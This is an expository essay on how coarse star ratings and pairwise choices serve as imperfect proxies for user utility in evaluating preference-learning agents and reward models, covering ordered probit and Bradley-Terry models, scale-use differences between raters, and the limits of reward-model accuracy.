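# Coarse ratings as a proxy for user preferences in evaluating preference-learning systems

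## What the evaluator wants to know and what a rating records

A preference-learning system (an agent, for short) is software that tries to find out what a user wants and act on it. Examples include film recommenders and chatbots that companies tune on people's judgments of their answers. To judge how well an agent does its job, an evaluator would like to observe how much each user valued what the agent did. This is almost never possible, so evaluators use coarse ratings, which are reports on a scale with few levels, such as one to five stars or a thumb up or down. Ratings used this way are proxy feedback, meaning observable reports that stand in for the value itself.

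In an invented example, two cooking assistants serve the same users for a month, and an evaluator must say which one serves them better. Assistant A averages 3.9 stars and assistant B averages 3.7. The obvious answer is A, which may well be right, but the evaluator wants to know how people's dinners went. The 0.2-star gap is a difference between average ratings, and errors can enter at several points between the dinner and the average.

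### The links between an outcome and a score

The process starts with an outcome, such as a good meal, a ruined pan, or a user who gave up and ordered pizza. The outcome's utility is a number for how much the user values it. The user forms an impression of how things went (felt utility) and picks a rating. The system records that rating, or records nothing, and the evaluator turns the recorded ratings into a score.

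The possible error in the link from outcome to utility is conceptual, because the user may have no settled value for the outcome. If so, there is no fixed number for the later links to distort.

Felt utility can differ from utility because users can misjudge the help they received. A user who gets an unsafe canning time in fluent prose may be happy with the answer for several days before the harm appears. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how much it matters who does the rating. It analyses a year of conversations with a cooking and DIY assistant on Alexa, Amazon's voice platform. Three annotators rated 100 transcripts from the user's point of view. When the stars were reduced to positive or negative, the annotators' ratings correlated well with one another (0.70) but poorly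 with the users' (0.24). Ferreira and colleagues attribute this to the annotators being stricter, with an average of 2.7 against the users' 3.4. This comparison seems to overstate the difference. They drew 20 conversations from each star level, so the users' average on those 100 conversations must be exactly 3.0, which makes the gap 0.3 rather than 0.7. Strictness therefore explains less than it seems to, and the two groups did judge the same conversations differently. It is also unclear which group was closer to utility, since the annotators could spot a wrong answer but only the user knew how the food tasted.

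Next the user converts a feeling into a star rating, using what we call a reporting function. This function includes the user's thresholds, which are the levels of felt utility at which one rating changes to the next. Thresholds differ between users, so two people with the same felt utility can give different ratings. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) lists other problems with such scales, including that raters may favour one region of the scale and that its granularity can't be refined afterwards. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, cite internal studies by Amazon's Alexa team in which users gave several conversations the same score but still had a clear rank order among them, so the scores left out some of what the users preferred.

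The main error in recording ratings is that many users don't give one. Users rated 16.7% of the 30,000 conversations that Ferreira and colleagues studied, and the ratings clustered at one and five stars, which suggests that people mostly rate after a very good or very bad experience. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) reports that in an earlier Amazon chatbot competition, users rated fewer than half of the conversations, and each rating covered a whole conversation, however many good and bad turns it held. The missing ratings can easily matter more than the recorded ones. Suppose the two invented assistants also had a response rate of 16.7%. A's lead would disappear if B's non-raters would have given just 0.04 stars more on average than A's non-raters.

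The last link is from recorded ratings to a score, where the evaluator's own choices introduce error. An average treats every step on the scale as equally large. A cut-off avoids that assumption but assumes a boundary between dissatisfaction and satisfaction. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020) places this boundary at 3.5, so three stars counts as dissatisfaction, whereas Ferreira and colleagues counted three stars as positive when they compared users with annotators.

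Liang and colleagues had two researchers compare about 400 pairs of conversations with the same chatbot and judge which would make a user more likely to come back. When the users' own ratings differed by one star, the researchers disagreed with the order 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. At a gap of four stars, they still disagreed 16% of the time. Some of this disagreement surely comes from the researchers misjudging the users. Liang and colleagues accept that a large number of ratings can still show which of two systems is better, even when each one is noisy. This is true if the noise is random, but collecting more ratings from people who like to rate doesn't reveal the preferences of users who stay silent.

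### Order and size

Ordinal information gives only the order of outcomes, such as that one dinner was better than another. Cardinal information also gives the relative size of the differences. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) illustrate why an evaluator needs the sizes. In their example, one language model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement they value at 100. A rival is slightly more polished on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. The rival wins on two prompts out of three but loses on total utility, by 100 to 0.4.

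They turn this into an impossibility theorem: no algorithm given only which response won each comparison can pick the most preferred model for every possible set of preferences and every set of available models. This is a worst-case result, and counting wins works fine if two agents differ by roughly similar amounts wherever they differ. But the evaluator cannot determine from ordinal data alone whether this condition holds.

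Whitfill and Slocum point out that one star out of five is not meaningfully five times less good than five, although the numerals make the scale look cardinal. Averaging raises a slightly different problem because it treats every one-star step as equal, and the step from one star to two may not be worth as much to a user as the step from four to five.

If nobody can observe utility, where could sizes come from at all? The classic answer uses gambles. Suppose a user ranks an excellent dinner above a decent one and a decent one above a ruined one. Offer a choice between the decent dinner for certain and a gamble that yields the excellent dinner with probability $p$ and the ruined one otherwise, and adjust $p$ until the user doesn't care which they get. Set the utility of the ruined dinner to 0 and of the excellent one to 1. Then

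$$u(\text{decent}) = p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p$$

If the user is indifferent at $p = 0.9$, the step from ruined to decent is nine times the step from decent to excellent. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a utility function exists whenever preferences satisfy four conditions. The person can compare any two options (completeness). The comparisons don't run in circles (transitivity). For any option ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is equally good (continuity). Mixing the same third option into both sides of a choice never reverses it (independence). The function's zero and unit are arbitrary, so ratios of differences are meaningful within one person, but the theorem gives no way to compare one person's unit with another's. An evaluator who averages utility over users has to add an assumption about how their units compare. Questions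 about willingness to pay can also measure the size of a preference, under different assumptions.

In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert judges that essentially none of these conditions hold in training from human feedback, because people's preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and can become circular when the options are complex.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

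Developers of AI systems face a version of the evaluator's problem, because they need a number to train on. In reinforcement learning, where a program adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time, the reward defines the goal, and for most real tasks nobody can write it down. Developers can instead use a reward model, which is trained on human feedback to assign a number to an output. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) sort the ways of learning a reward model by the kind of feedback used: demonstrations by experts, descriptions of a goal state, or people's preferences between alternatives. Chatbot developers usually use preferences. Annotators choose between two responses to a prompt, and developers fit a reward model to the choices and then train the chatbot's policy (its rule for producing outputs) to score highly on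 that model.

The step from choices to numbers nearly always uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers response $y_2$ to response $y_1$ a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_2) - r(y_1))}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the function $r$ that makes the annotators' choices most probable. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

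Choices are ordinal, but they can produce a cardinal number because people choose inconsistently, and how often they pick one option over another determines the size of the difference in reward. The formula is the two-option case of a more general assumption, Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of picking an option is proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At $\beta = 0$ people choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach perfect choice. Differences in reward therefore reflect how reliably people pick one option over the other, and they measure value only if that reliability rises in step with what is at stake.

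Whitfill and Slocum argue that choice frequencies don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Nearly everyone prefers correct health information to dangerous misinformation, but nearly everyone also prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one. Both choice frequencies are near 100%, so Bradley-Terry gives the two improvements about equal weight. They add that real datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency. A reward model can partly make up for this lack of data by pooling similar pairs, but even unlimited data would not solve the first problem.

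### Predicting feedback and producing value

An evaluator might mean either of two things by an agent's score. One is how well the agent predicts feedback it has not seen. For a recommender, the measure is the gap between predicted and actual stars. For a reward model, it is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the response people preferred above the other. The second thing a score might mean is the utility of the agent's actions, averaged over the people it acts for. Prediction is much easier to score, because it needs only more feedback of the kind already at hand. The star averages in the cooking case are an attempt to score utility, using stars as a substitute.

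A system that predicts preferences well won't necessarily act well. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models and found that the more accurate reward models mostly didn't produce better policies. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for versions of the accuracy measure they had designed to do better.

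This is partly because the effect of an error depends on where it falls. A reward model that ranks two terrible answers in the wrong order loses accuracy, but the error does no harm if the policy never produces either answer. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes the related point that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's outputs differ from those the policy generates during training. Shang and colleagues also prove that some errors help. Training raises the probability of any answer that beats the current average, and raises it most for answers the policy already gives often, so a common, mediocre answer can gain probability and stall progress towards a rare, excellent one. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score prevents this stall.

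This evidence is limited because Shang and colleagues had no access to anyone's utility, so they simulated it with another reward model. They report similar trends when a GPT model judged the outputs instead, but its judgments are also only a proxy for utility. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", and this experiment shows the weakness of one proxy by measuring it against another.

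### Whether there is a preference to measure

All of this assumes that the user has a utility function that the ratings could fail to capture. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this assumption is often false. On its account, people construct preferences from reasons and values when they face a choice, and sometimes those values don't reduce to a common scale. In the paper's example, someone choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom may prefer neither and yet not find them equal. Such preferences are incomplete, so no single utility function can represent them exactly.

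Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) support the same objection with data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In one dataset, an annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, of harmfulness ratings, someone gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases of conflicting scores for identical content. They classified 57% as non-attitudes, which are answers from people with no underlying opinion, and 32% as preferences made up on the spot.

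The 44 cases were in the sample because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so 57% is a share of the inconsistencies and doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are. In the wider set of near-duplicate pairs from the same data, 136 of 683, about a fifth, differed by that much. The median annotator's scores differed by that much on 56% of their own pairs, which suggests that a minority who contributed many pairs supplied much of the consistency. The reactor is a strong case for the objection, but the greeting is a weak one because very little depends on how anyone values "Hi there!"

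Both groups of critics accept that preferences can sometimes be measured. Ghafouri and colleagues think stable preferences plausibly underlie many judgments between clearly better and worse responses. Tan and colleagues accept a single reward number in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are used to trading cost against quality. Cooking help is presumably another such setting.

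To answer this objection, the evaluator must name a specific target. "What the user would say the next day, after eating the dinner and learning of any mistakes in the recipe" is definite enough to measure a rating's error against, while "what the user wants" is too vague. Where a judgment varies with context, the target can be an average over contexts. Somebody who chooses A over B in 75% of settings then has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often a defensible reading. They also list signs that a judgment reflects a real preference, such as whether it is stable over time, survives rewording and predicts what the person does. An evaluator can check a proposed target for these signs and should record "no preference" where it lacks them.

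What the evaluator wants to measure can change which agent scores best. *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes shoppers who form preferences only as they learn what is on offer. They have no view on the lug depth of a boot sole, for example, until someone explains it. Earlier work modelled users as experts with a ready answer on every feature. With such a user, the best strategy is to ask about everything at the start, and gpt-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions. An evaluator who wants to measure the preference a shopper ends up with would have to give an agent credit for explaining lug depth as well as for asking about it.

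Judgment after reflection or experience is a decent default, and Tan and colleagues treat it as a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they have learned something, but badly when their values shift or adapt to an addictive environment. The later judgment is then no better informed than the earlier one, and the agent may have helped to produce it. This worry is small when someone judges a recipe a day later. It is the main worry when someone talks to a companion chatbot every evening for a year, and waiting longer before asking makes it worse.

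## How a user's utility becomes a star rating

Suppose the evaluator has settled on a target, such as what the user would think of the dinner the next day, and this target has a definite utility $u$. To use stars as evidence about $u$, the evaluator needs a model of how users get from one to the other. The simplest model treats the rating $R$ as utility plus random error:

$$R = a + bu + \varepsilon$$

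Here $a$ and $b$ are fixed numbers and the error $\varepsilon$ averages zero. If this model were right, each extra unit of utility would add $b$ stars, the errors would cancel over many ratings, and the agent with the higher average rating would also have the higher average utility. Few evaluators write this model down, but anyone who treats average stars as a measure of average utility relies on it. The model can't be quite right, because ratings stop at five stars. A user who gave five stars to a very good dinner can't give a higher rating to a better one.

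### The ordered probit model

The ordered probit model, a standard alternative in statistics, adds the error before the user picks a rating. The user's felt utility is $u + \sigma z$, where $z$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the size of the error. The user compares this felt utility with four thresholds, $\theta_1 < \theta_2 < \theta_3 < \theta_4$, and gives one star if it is at or below $\theta_1$, two stars if it is between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and so on, up to five stars if it is above $\theta_4$.

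The rating is $k$ or lower exactly when $u + \sigma z \le \theta_k$, which is the same as $z \le (\theta_k - u)/\sigma$. So

$$P(R \le k) = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta_k - u}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $x$. The chance of exactly $k$ stars is this probability minus the same expression for $k-1$. The average follows from the fact that a rating equals one plus the number of thresholds that the feeling exceeds:

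$$E[R] = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \Phi\left(\frac{u - \theta_k}{\sigma}\right)$$

The table applies these formulas to an invented user with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and noise of $\sigma = 1$. The other calculations in the cooking examples use the same user unless otherwise noted.

| Utility | Expected stars | Gain over the row above | Chance of five stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | | 7% |
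| 1 | 3.93 | 0.93 | 31% |
| 2 | 4.62 | 0.69 | 69% |
| 3 | 4.93 | 0.31 | 93% |

Each row adds one unit of utility, but the third unit adds only a third as many stars as the first. Below zero, the drops shrink in the same way, with utilities of −1, −2 and −3 giving 2.07, 1.38 and 1.07 stars. The curve is therefore S-shaped, fairly straight in the middle and flat at both ends.

Noise makes average ratings more informative in this model. Without it, utilities of 0.6 and 1.4 would both get four stars every time, and no number of ratings could separate them. With $\sigma = 1$, their averages are 3.57 and 4.25, because the better outcome crosses the top threshold more often. But the noise doesn't cancel as it does in the simple model. Doubling $\sigma$ to 2 cuts the expected rating at utility 2 from 4.62 to 4.23, since a bad mood can put a rating several stars below the average and a good mood can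 put it only a fraction of a star above. Two agents that deliver the same utility can therefore get different averages just because one has more erratic raters.

Ratings don't determine the unit of utility. If an evaluator doubles $u$, $\sigma$ and every threshold, all the probabilities stay the same. Evaluators usually set $\sigma = 1$, which measures utility in units of the noise. The normal distribution is also an assumption, and five categories are too few to test it well. This matters because a different scale for utility can reverse the order of two averages.

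### A better agent with fewer stars

Suppose agent A always delivers a dinner worth 1, and agent B delivers a superb dinner worth 3 half the time and a slightly disappointing one worth −0.5 the other half. A gets more stars, even though B's dinners are worth more on average (1.25).

| Agent | Mean utility | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Average stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
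| A | 1.00 | 1% | 6% | 24% | 38% | 31% | 3.93 |
| B | 1.25 | 8% | 17% | 17% | 10% | 48% | 3.72 |

B's superb dinner has 2 units more utility than A's dinner and is rated 1.0 stars higher. B's disappointing dinner has only 1.5 units less utility than A's but is rated 1.4 stars lower. More ratings would only make the evaluator more certain of the wrong order. B could not close the gap by making its superb dinners even better, because each can get at most five stars. With the disappointing half of its dinners rated 2.52, B's average can never exceed 3.76.

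The flat bottom of the curve causes the opposite problem, which is probably worse. Suppose agent C always delivers utility 0, which earns 3.00 stars. Agent D delivers 0.5 nine times out of ten, but the tenth time it gives someone food poisoning, with a utility of −6. D's mean utility is −0.15, lower than C's, but D averages 3.23 stars. One star is the lowest rating a user can give, so food poisoning lowers the average about as much as a burnt crust does.

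The distribution of ratings contains more information than the average. B gets five stars on 48% of dinners, against A's 31%, and an evaluator who looked at the table would suspect that B's quality varies. If B's superb dinners are all soups and its disappointing ones are all breads, the evaluator can recover B's mean utility by converting the average rating for each dish type to utility before averaging. Soups average 4.93 stars and breads 2.52, and solving the formula for $u$ gives 3 and −0.5, whose mean is 1.25. This works only if the evaluator knows the thresholds and every user shares them.

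### Users with different thresholds

Users probably don't all have the same thresholds. If a lenient user's thresholds are all 0.5 lower than in the table, that user gives an outcome with utility 0 an average of 3.48 stars instead of 3.00. That difference is more than twice the 0.2-star gap between the two cooking assistants from the start of the discussion, even though the dinners are identical. At utility 3, the same leniency adds only 0.05 stars, because most users already give five. Users can also differ in how readily they use the ends of the scale. A user whose thresholds are twice as far apart gives an outcome with utility 1 an average of 3.50 stars, compared with 3.93 from the user in the table.

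Researchers who use surveys to study happiness, health and political attitudes have worried for decades that two people may mean different things by the same rating. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) lists this among three concerns behind scepticism about rating scales, and adds that a person's 6 out of 10 today may not mean what it meant a year ago.

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposes anchoring vignettes as one remedy when people interpret the same question differently. Respondents use the same scale to rate themselves and hypothetical people in short written descriptions. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so if two people rate one differently, they must be using the scale differently.

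An evaluator could adapt this to cooking. All users read about Maria, whose dinner tasted good but reached the table forty minutes late. Two users each give their own dinner four stars. The first also gives Maria's dinner four, and the second gives it two. So the first user's dinner was about as good as Maria's, and the second user's was better. King and colleagues' simpler correction works roughly this way, replacing each raw rating with its position relative to the vignettes. Their other correction is a statistical model, essentially an ordered probit whose thresholds vary with the respondent's characteristics. It saves money because only some respondents need to rate the vignettes. Salomon, Tandon and Murray (2004), in *Comparability of self rated health*, surveyed 3,012 people in six countries about their own health and had only 406 of them rate the vignettes. These described fixed levels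 of health on dimensions such as mobility.

The method assumes that respondents take the vignette to describe the same level of whatever is being rated, and that they apply the same thresholds to Maria as to themselves. Either assumption can fail. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) repeats the objection that people differ in how much they empathise with the person described, and that they fill in missing details from their own lives. For example, a user with small children may assume that Maria has some too, and that the forty minutes were therefore much worse for her.

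Benjamin and colleagues instead use calibration questions, which have the same correct answer for everybody but no physical units. One asks how dark a circle is on a slider from 0 to 100, a judgment that doesn't require empathy. They asked 3,358 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk 18 calibration questions, some of them vignettes, along with questions about well-being. People who gave higher numbers for things like circles also tended to give higher numbers for their own lives, and people who spread their answers widely on one set of questions did so on the other.

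They summarise each person's use of the scale with two numbers, a shifter and a stretcher. If $m$ is the average respondent's answer to a question, then person $i$, apart from random error, answers

$$a_i + b_i m$$

Someone with $a_i = 10$ and $b_i = 0.8$ would answer 50 where the average person answers 50, and 82 where the average person answers 90. This person therefore looks strict only on questions the average person rates above 50. Benjamin and colleagues found this kind of pattern between demographic groups. Many groups gave similar answers to calibration questions with an average answer of about 70, but diverged on questions with an average of about 55.

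Benjamin and colleagues assume the straight-line form, though they report that it fits their calibration data well. Calibrating with circles alone also assumes that scale use carries over fully from circles to life satisfaction. They estimate that about three fifths of the variation in scale use is general and the rest is specific to the subject, so this calibration would leave some differences in scale use uncorrected. Scale use is also only partly stable over time. When they asked again after a median of seven weeks, about half of the variation in the shifter and nearly 90% of the variation in the stretcher had persisted.

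In Benjamin and colleagues' data, the correction barely changed the relationship between life satisfaction and demographic traits, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. The average life satisfaction answer falls in a part of the scale that people use similarly, unlike the average anxiety answer. Removing response error and differences in scale use together cut the measured variance of well-being by more than half. As a check, Benjamin and colleagues asked people for their height in ordinary units and on the 0–100 scale, and the correction made the two answers agree more closely.

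Benjamin and colleagues designed the method for sliders, although they found similar links between calibration answers and well-being answers on scales with few options. With a realistic number of calibration questions, their estimates for individuals are biased and noisy, so they correct group averages and variances instead. An evaluator could use the method to adjust an agent's mean rating but shouldn't expect it to correct each user's rating.

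Some users differ in ways that shifting and stretching the scale can't capture. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studied survey respondents who use only a few focal points of the scale, like a user who gives only one, three or five stars. Less education predicted this habit, and lower income did too, to a lesser extent. Ignoring the habit biased the estimated effects of education and income on life satisfaction. In an ordered probit, a user who never gives four stars has third and fourth thresholds in the same place, which shifting or stretching another user's evenly spaced thresholds can't produce.

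The easiest way to control for leniency is to assign users to agents at random. Both agents then get the same mix of lenient and strict raters, so leniency alone can't create a gap between their ratings. Random assignment doesn't correct for the curve, so A would still beat B. It also fails if an agent changes its users' thresholds. After a month with an excellent assistant, users may want a better dinner before they give four stars.

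### Ratings far from every threshold

Some ratings carry very little information about utility, even when the thresholds are known and all users share them. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (Hu, Ahn and Jasin, 2026) shows this for a company that must choose a few items to send to all its customers, such as five recipes out of forty. The company first asks for ratings to learn each item's average utility $w$ across customers. The paper models these ratings using an ordered probit with known, shared thresholds. The noise, whose standard deviation is set to 1, represents differences in taste between customers, not the inconsistency of one person who rates the same thing twice.

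They measure how precisely one rating pins down $w$ by its Fisher information:

$$I(w) = \sum_{s=1}^{5} \frac{\left[\phi(\theta_{s-1} - w) - \phi(\theta_s - w)\right]^2}{P(R = s)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the height of the normal curve, $\theta_0 = -\infty$ and $\theta_5 = \infty$. The term in square brackets is the rate at which the chance of $s$ stars changes as $w$ rises. When $w$ is near a threshold, customers split between neighbouring ratings, and the split shifts quickly with $w$. When $w$ is far from every threshold, almost everyone gives the same rating, and a small change in $w$ barely affects the ratings. Observing one customer's utility directly would give information of 1, and every rating scale gives less.

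With the thresholds from the cooking example, information is 0.91 at a utility of 0, 0.64 at 2, 0.27 at 3 and 0.05 at 4. An evaluator would need about 18 times as many ratings to estimate a utility of 4 as precisely as a utility of 0.

Hu and colleagues' simulations show that ignoring this can lead an analyst to underestimate the estimation error. In one simulation with 60 items and 1,000 ratings of each, they predicted the error by assuming that every rating of an item carried the same, average amount of information. The actual mean squared error was about twice the prediction for five-point ratings and about four times the prediction for like/dislike answers. Items far from every threshold caused most of the excess.

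This matters little to the company, because it only has to pick the best few items. A poor estimate of a recipe that is clearly in or clearly out doesn't change the selection. Hu and colleagues therefore measure information at the cutoff, the value that separates the chosen items from the rest. This measure predicts the loss from wrong choices to within about 7% for 1 to 100 ratings per item. By the same reasoning, the company should ask mainly about items near the cutoff. On ratings from the film site MovieLens, doing so reduced the loss by 6 to 25% compared with spreading questions evenly. Asking about the films with the most uncertain values did no better than an even spread.

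In the film data, the position of a threshold can also matter as much as the number of levels. For a company choosing 10 films out of 200, Hu and colleagues put the information in a five-point rating at 0.78 and in a like/dislike answer at 0.45. They placed the boundary for a like between three and four stars, well below the quality of the films in contention. By their formula, 0.45 corresponds to a film that about 83% of viewers would like, so one more like adds little information. A five-point answer is therefore worth about 1.7 like/dislike answers, enough to justify the longer scale unless it cuts completed responses by more than about 40%. The ratio depends on how many films the company wants, falling from 1.83 for 5 films to 1.63 for 20 as the cutoff moves closer to the boundary for a like.

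An evaluator who wants an agent's average utility is worse off than the company, because outcomes far from the thresholds count equally towards that average. An assistant that always delivers a utility of 3 gets 4.93 stars, and one that always delivers 4 gets 4.99. Lower on the scale, the same utility gap separates 3.00 stars from 3.93. A handful of users who never give anyone five stars could produce or hide a gap of 0.06, and more ratings would reduce the random error but not that distortion. The evaluator might do better to ask a harder question, such as whether the dinner was among the best the user had cooked this year, which puts a threshold where the two assistants differ. Hu and colleagues mention this kind of rewording as future work.

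### Ordered labels in reward models

Developers of reward models face the same problem when annotators report how much better one response is than another. In two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, annotators compare two responses on a seven-level scale from significantly worse (−3) to significantly better (+3). A standard Bradley-Terry model uses only the direction of the preference, so some developers have added its strength by hand. For its Llama 2 models, for example, Meta's team tried a rule with step sizes that nobody had measured. The rule required an extra reward gap of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".

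Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the steps from data instead. Let $d = r(y) - r(y')$ be the difference between the rewards of the two responses. The chance that the annotator's label $Z$ is level $k$ or lower is then

$$P(Z \le k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\zeta_k - d)}}$$

with six thresholds $\zeta_k$ separating the seven levels. This is the ordered probit formula with logistic noise in place of normal noise, which makes it an ordered logit. With two levels and one threshold at zero, it reduces to Bradley-Terry. Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. The thresholds apply to differences between two responses, so they don't reveal how many stars a user would give to one response alone.

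Because the unit of utility is arbitrary, rewards and thresholds can keep growing during training. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training example between the right thresholds, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always improves the fit. This scaling is equivalent to assuming less noise in the annotators' ratings, and such data can't rule out that assumption. In their experiments, the thresholds kept growing until the researchers added a penalty on large ones.

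Ranking accuracy improves, but unevenly. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on the two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, and their best version beat all three hand-tuned methods in 7 of the 12 combinations. Predictions of preference strength improve more clearly. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 comparisons, the ordinal model came within one level of the annotator's label 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds for the hand-tuned models after training, and the best of those reached 48.7%. In a separate run on HelpSteer3, accuracy within one level was about 85% on validation data, so the figure depends a good deal on the dataset.

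They also report that errors became much less severe. When the ordinal model ranked a pair wrongly, the average reward gap was 0.50, against 3.83 for plain Bradley-Terry. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two models may not measure reward in the same unit, and the penalty on large thresholds also keeps rewards small. The number of errors, which doesn't depend on the unit, fell by a more modest 35%, from 433 to 282.

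Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one level to imitate badly calibrated annotators, such as lenient or strict raters. Even when every label was shifted, accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained on clean labels, and they credit the learned thresholds with absorbing the bias. But the model learns one set of thresholds for all annotators, so it can absorb a bias that they all share. The experiment is weak evidence that it could handle a dataset in which half the annotators are lenient and half are strict.

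*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead trains a model to give each response a probability distribution over whole-number ratings from 1 to 9. The training data are pairwise choices. Training raises the probability that a rating drawn from the chosen response's distribution is higher than one drawn from the rejected response's. This objective depends only on the order of the ratings, so replacing 1 to 9 with any nine increasing numbers would not change it.

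To score a single response, however, the method multiplies each rating by its probability and adds up the results:

$$r = \sum_{s=1}^{9} s \cdot p(s)$$

Averaging the possible ratings treats them as numbers, so the step from 1 to 2 counts as much as the step from 8 to 9. This assumption was never tested in training. The practical reason for averaging is that it breaks ties. Taking the most probable rating instead produced many ties and lowered benchmark performance by 8.7 to 17.5%.

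*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is in the same position with feedback from real users. It takes conversations from WildChat, a large collection of people's exchanges with chatbots, and uses a language model to judge from each follow-up message how satisfied the user was with the previous answer. In a sample of 10,000 messages, about 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Dropping the unclear cases left about 186,000 examples with four ordered labels: explicit rejection (1), error correction (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). Positive engagement mostly means that the user asked a relevant follow-up question, so even the order of the labels is partly a guess.

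Some labels also deliberately differ from the user's view. People complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels where they considered the refusal justified. Without those corrections, the reward model's accuracy on test cases where refusing was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. If an evaluator uses such a model to estimate user satisfaction, its scores on these requests will reflect the researchers' judgment of the refusal rather than the user's.

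For each boundary between labels, WildReward learns the probability that the label $y$ lies above it. Peng and colleagues point out that this respects the order of the labels without assuming equal intervals. At inference, when the trained model scores a new response $x$, they compute

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y > k \mid x)$$

This is the same sum as for the expected number of stars, but with three boundaries instead of four. It gives the average label, so the labels are again equally spaced. Moving a user from explicit rejection to error correction adds one point, as does moving them from engagement to satisfaction.

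The equal steps make no difference when one response is at least as likely as another to clear every boundary, because any increasing set of numbers would then give the same order. They matter when a response divides people. Suppose one response would certainly get positive engagement, for a score of 3, and another has a 60% chance of explicit satisfaction and a 40% chance of rejection, for a score of 2.8. If satisfaction were really worth three steps more than engagement instead of one, the second response would score 4.0 and rank higher. This is the same problem as with agents A and B, but in a reward model. Peng and colleagues use WildReward's scores to pick the better and worse responses for training a chatbot, so a wrong order would affect what the chatbot learns.

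An ordered logit can score each response by its underlying reward, as Afsharrad and colleagues do, instead of by an average of the labels. But as with Bradley-Terry, the reward is measured in units of the annotators' noise, and the distances between the model's thresholds depend on assuming that this noise is logistic and equally large for every comparison.

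## When average ratings can rank two agents

The example assumed a utility scale on which agent B's dinners were worth more than agent A's. An evaluator with real ratings has to choose the scale. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that this choice often determines which of two groups ranks higher, and that collecting more answers can't settle the question. They write about surveys in which people call themselves very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, but star ratings have the same structure.

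### Stretching the scale

Suppose for simplicity that ratings have no noise. A four-star rating then means that the user's utility fell between the third and fourth thresholds. The evaluator can't see where in this interval it fell, or how wide the interval is.

Replacing every utility $u$ with $g(u)$ and every threshold $\theta$ with $g(\theta)$, where $g$ is any increasing function, leaves every rating unchanged. For example, a dinner that fell between the third and fourth thresholds still does. The old and new scales therefore fit the ratings equally well, however many ratings there are. But the agent with the higher average utility on one scale can have the lower average on the other, because $g$ may stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

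The order of two averages stays the same under all such stretching only if, for any level of utility, the better agent is at least as likely as its rival to exceed it. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. It is enough because, if we line up each agent's dinners from worst to best, the better agent's dinner at each position is at least as good as the rival's, and an increasing function can't change that. Without dominance, the rival exceeds some level more often, and $g$ can stretch the scale at that level until this advantage outweighs everything else.

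The evaluator has to infer dominance from ratings, which is nearly impossible without assuming something about how utility is distributed. Bond and Lang show that in a survey with three answers, group A is certainly happier than group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least the share of B giving the middle one. The conditions are strict because the end categories have no outer limit, so even one person in A who gives the lowest answer could be miserable enough to pull A's average below B's.

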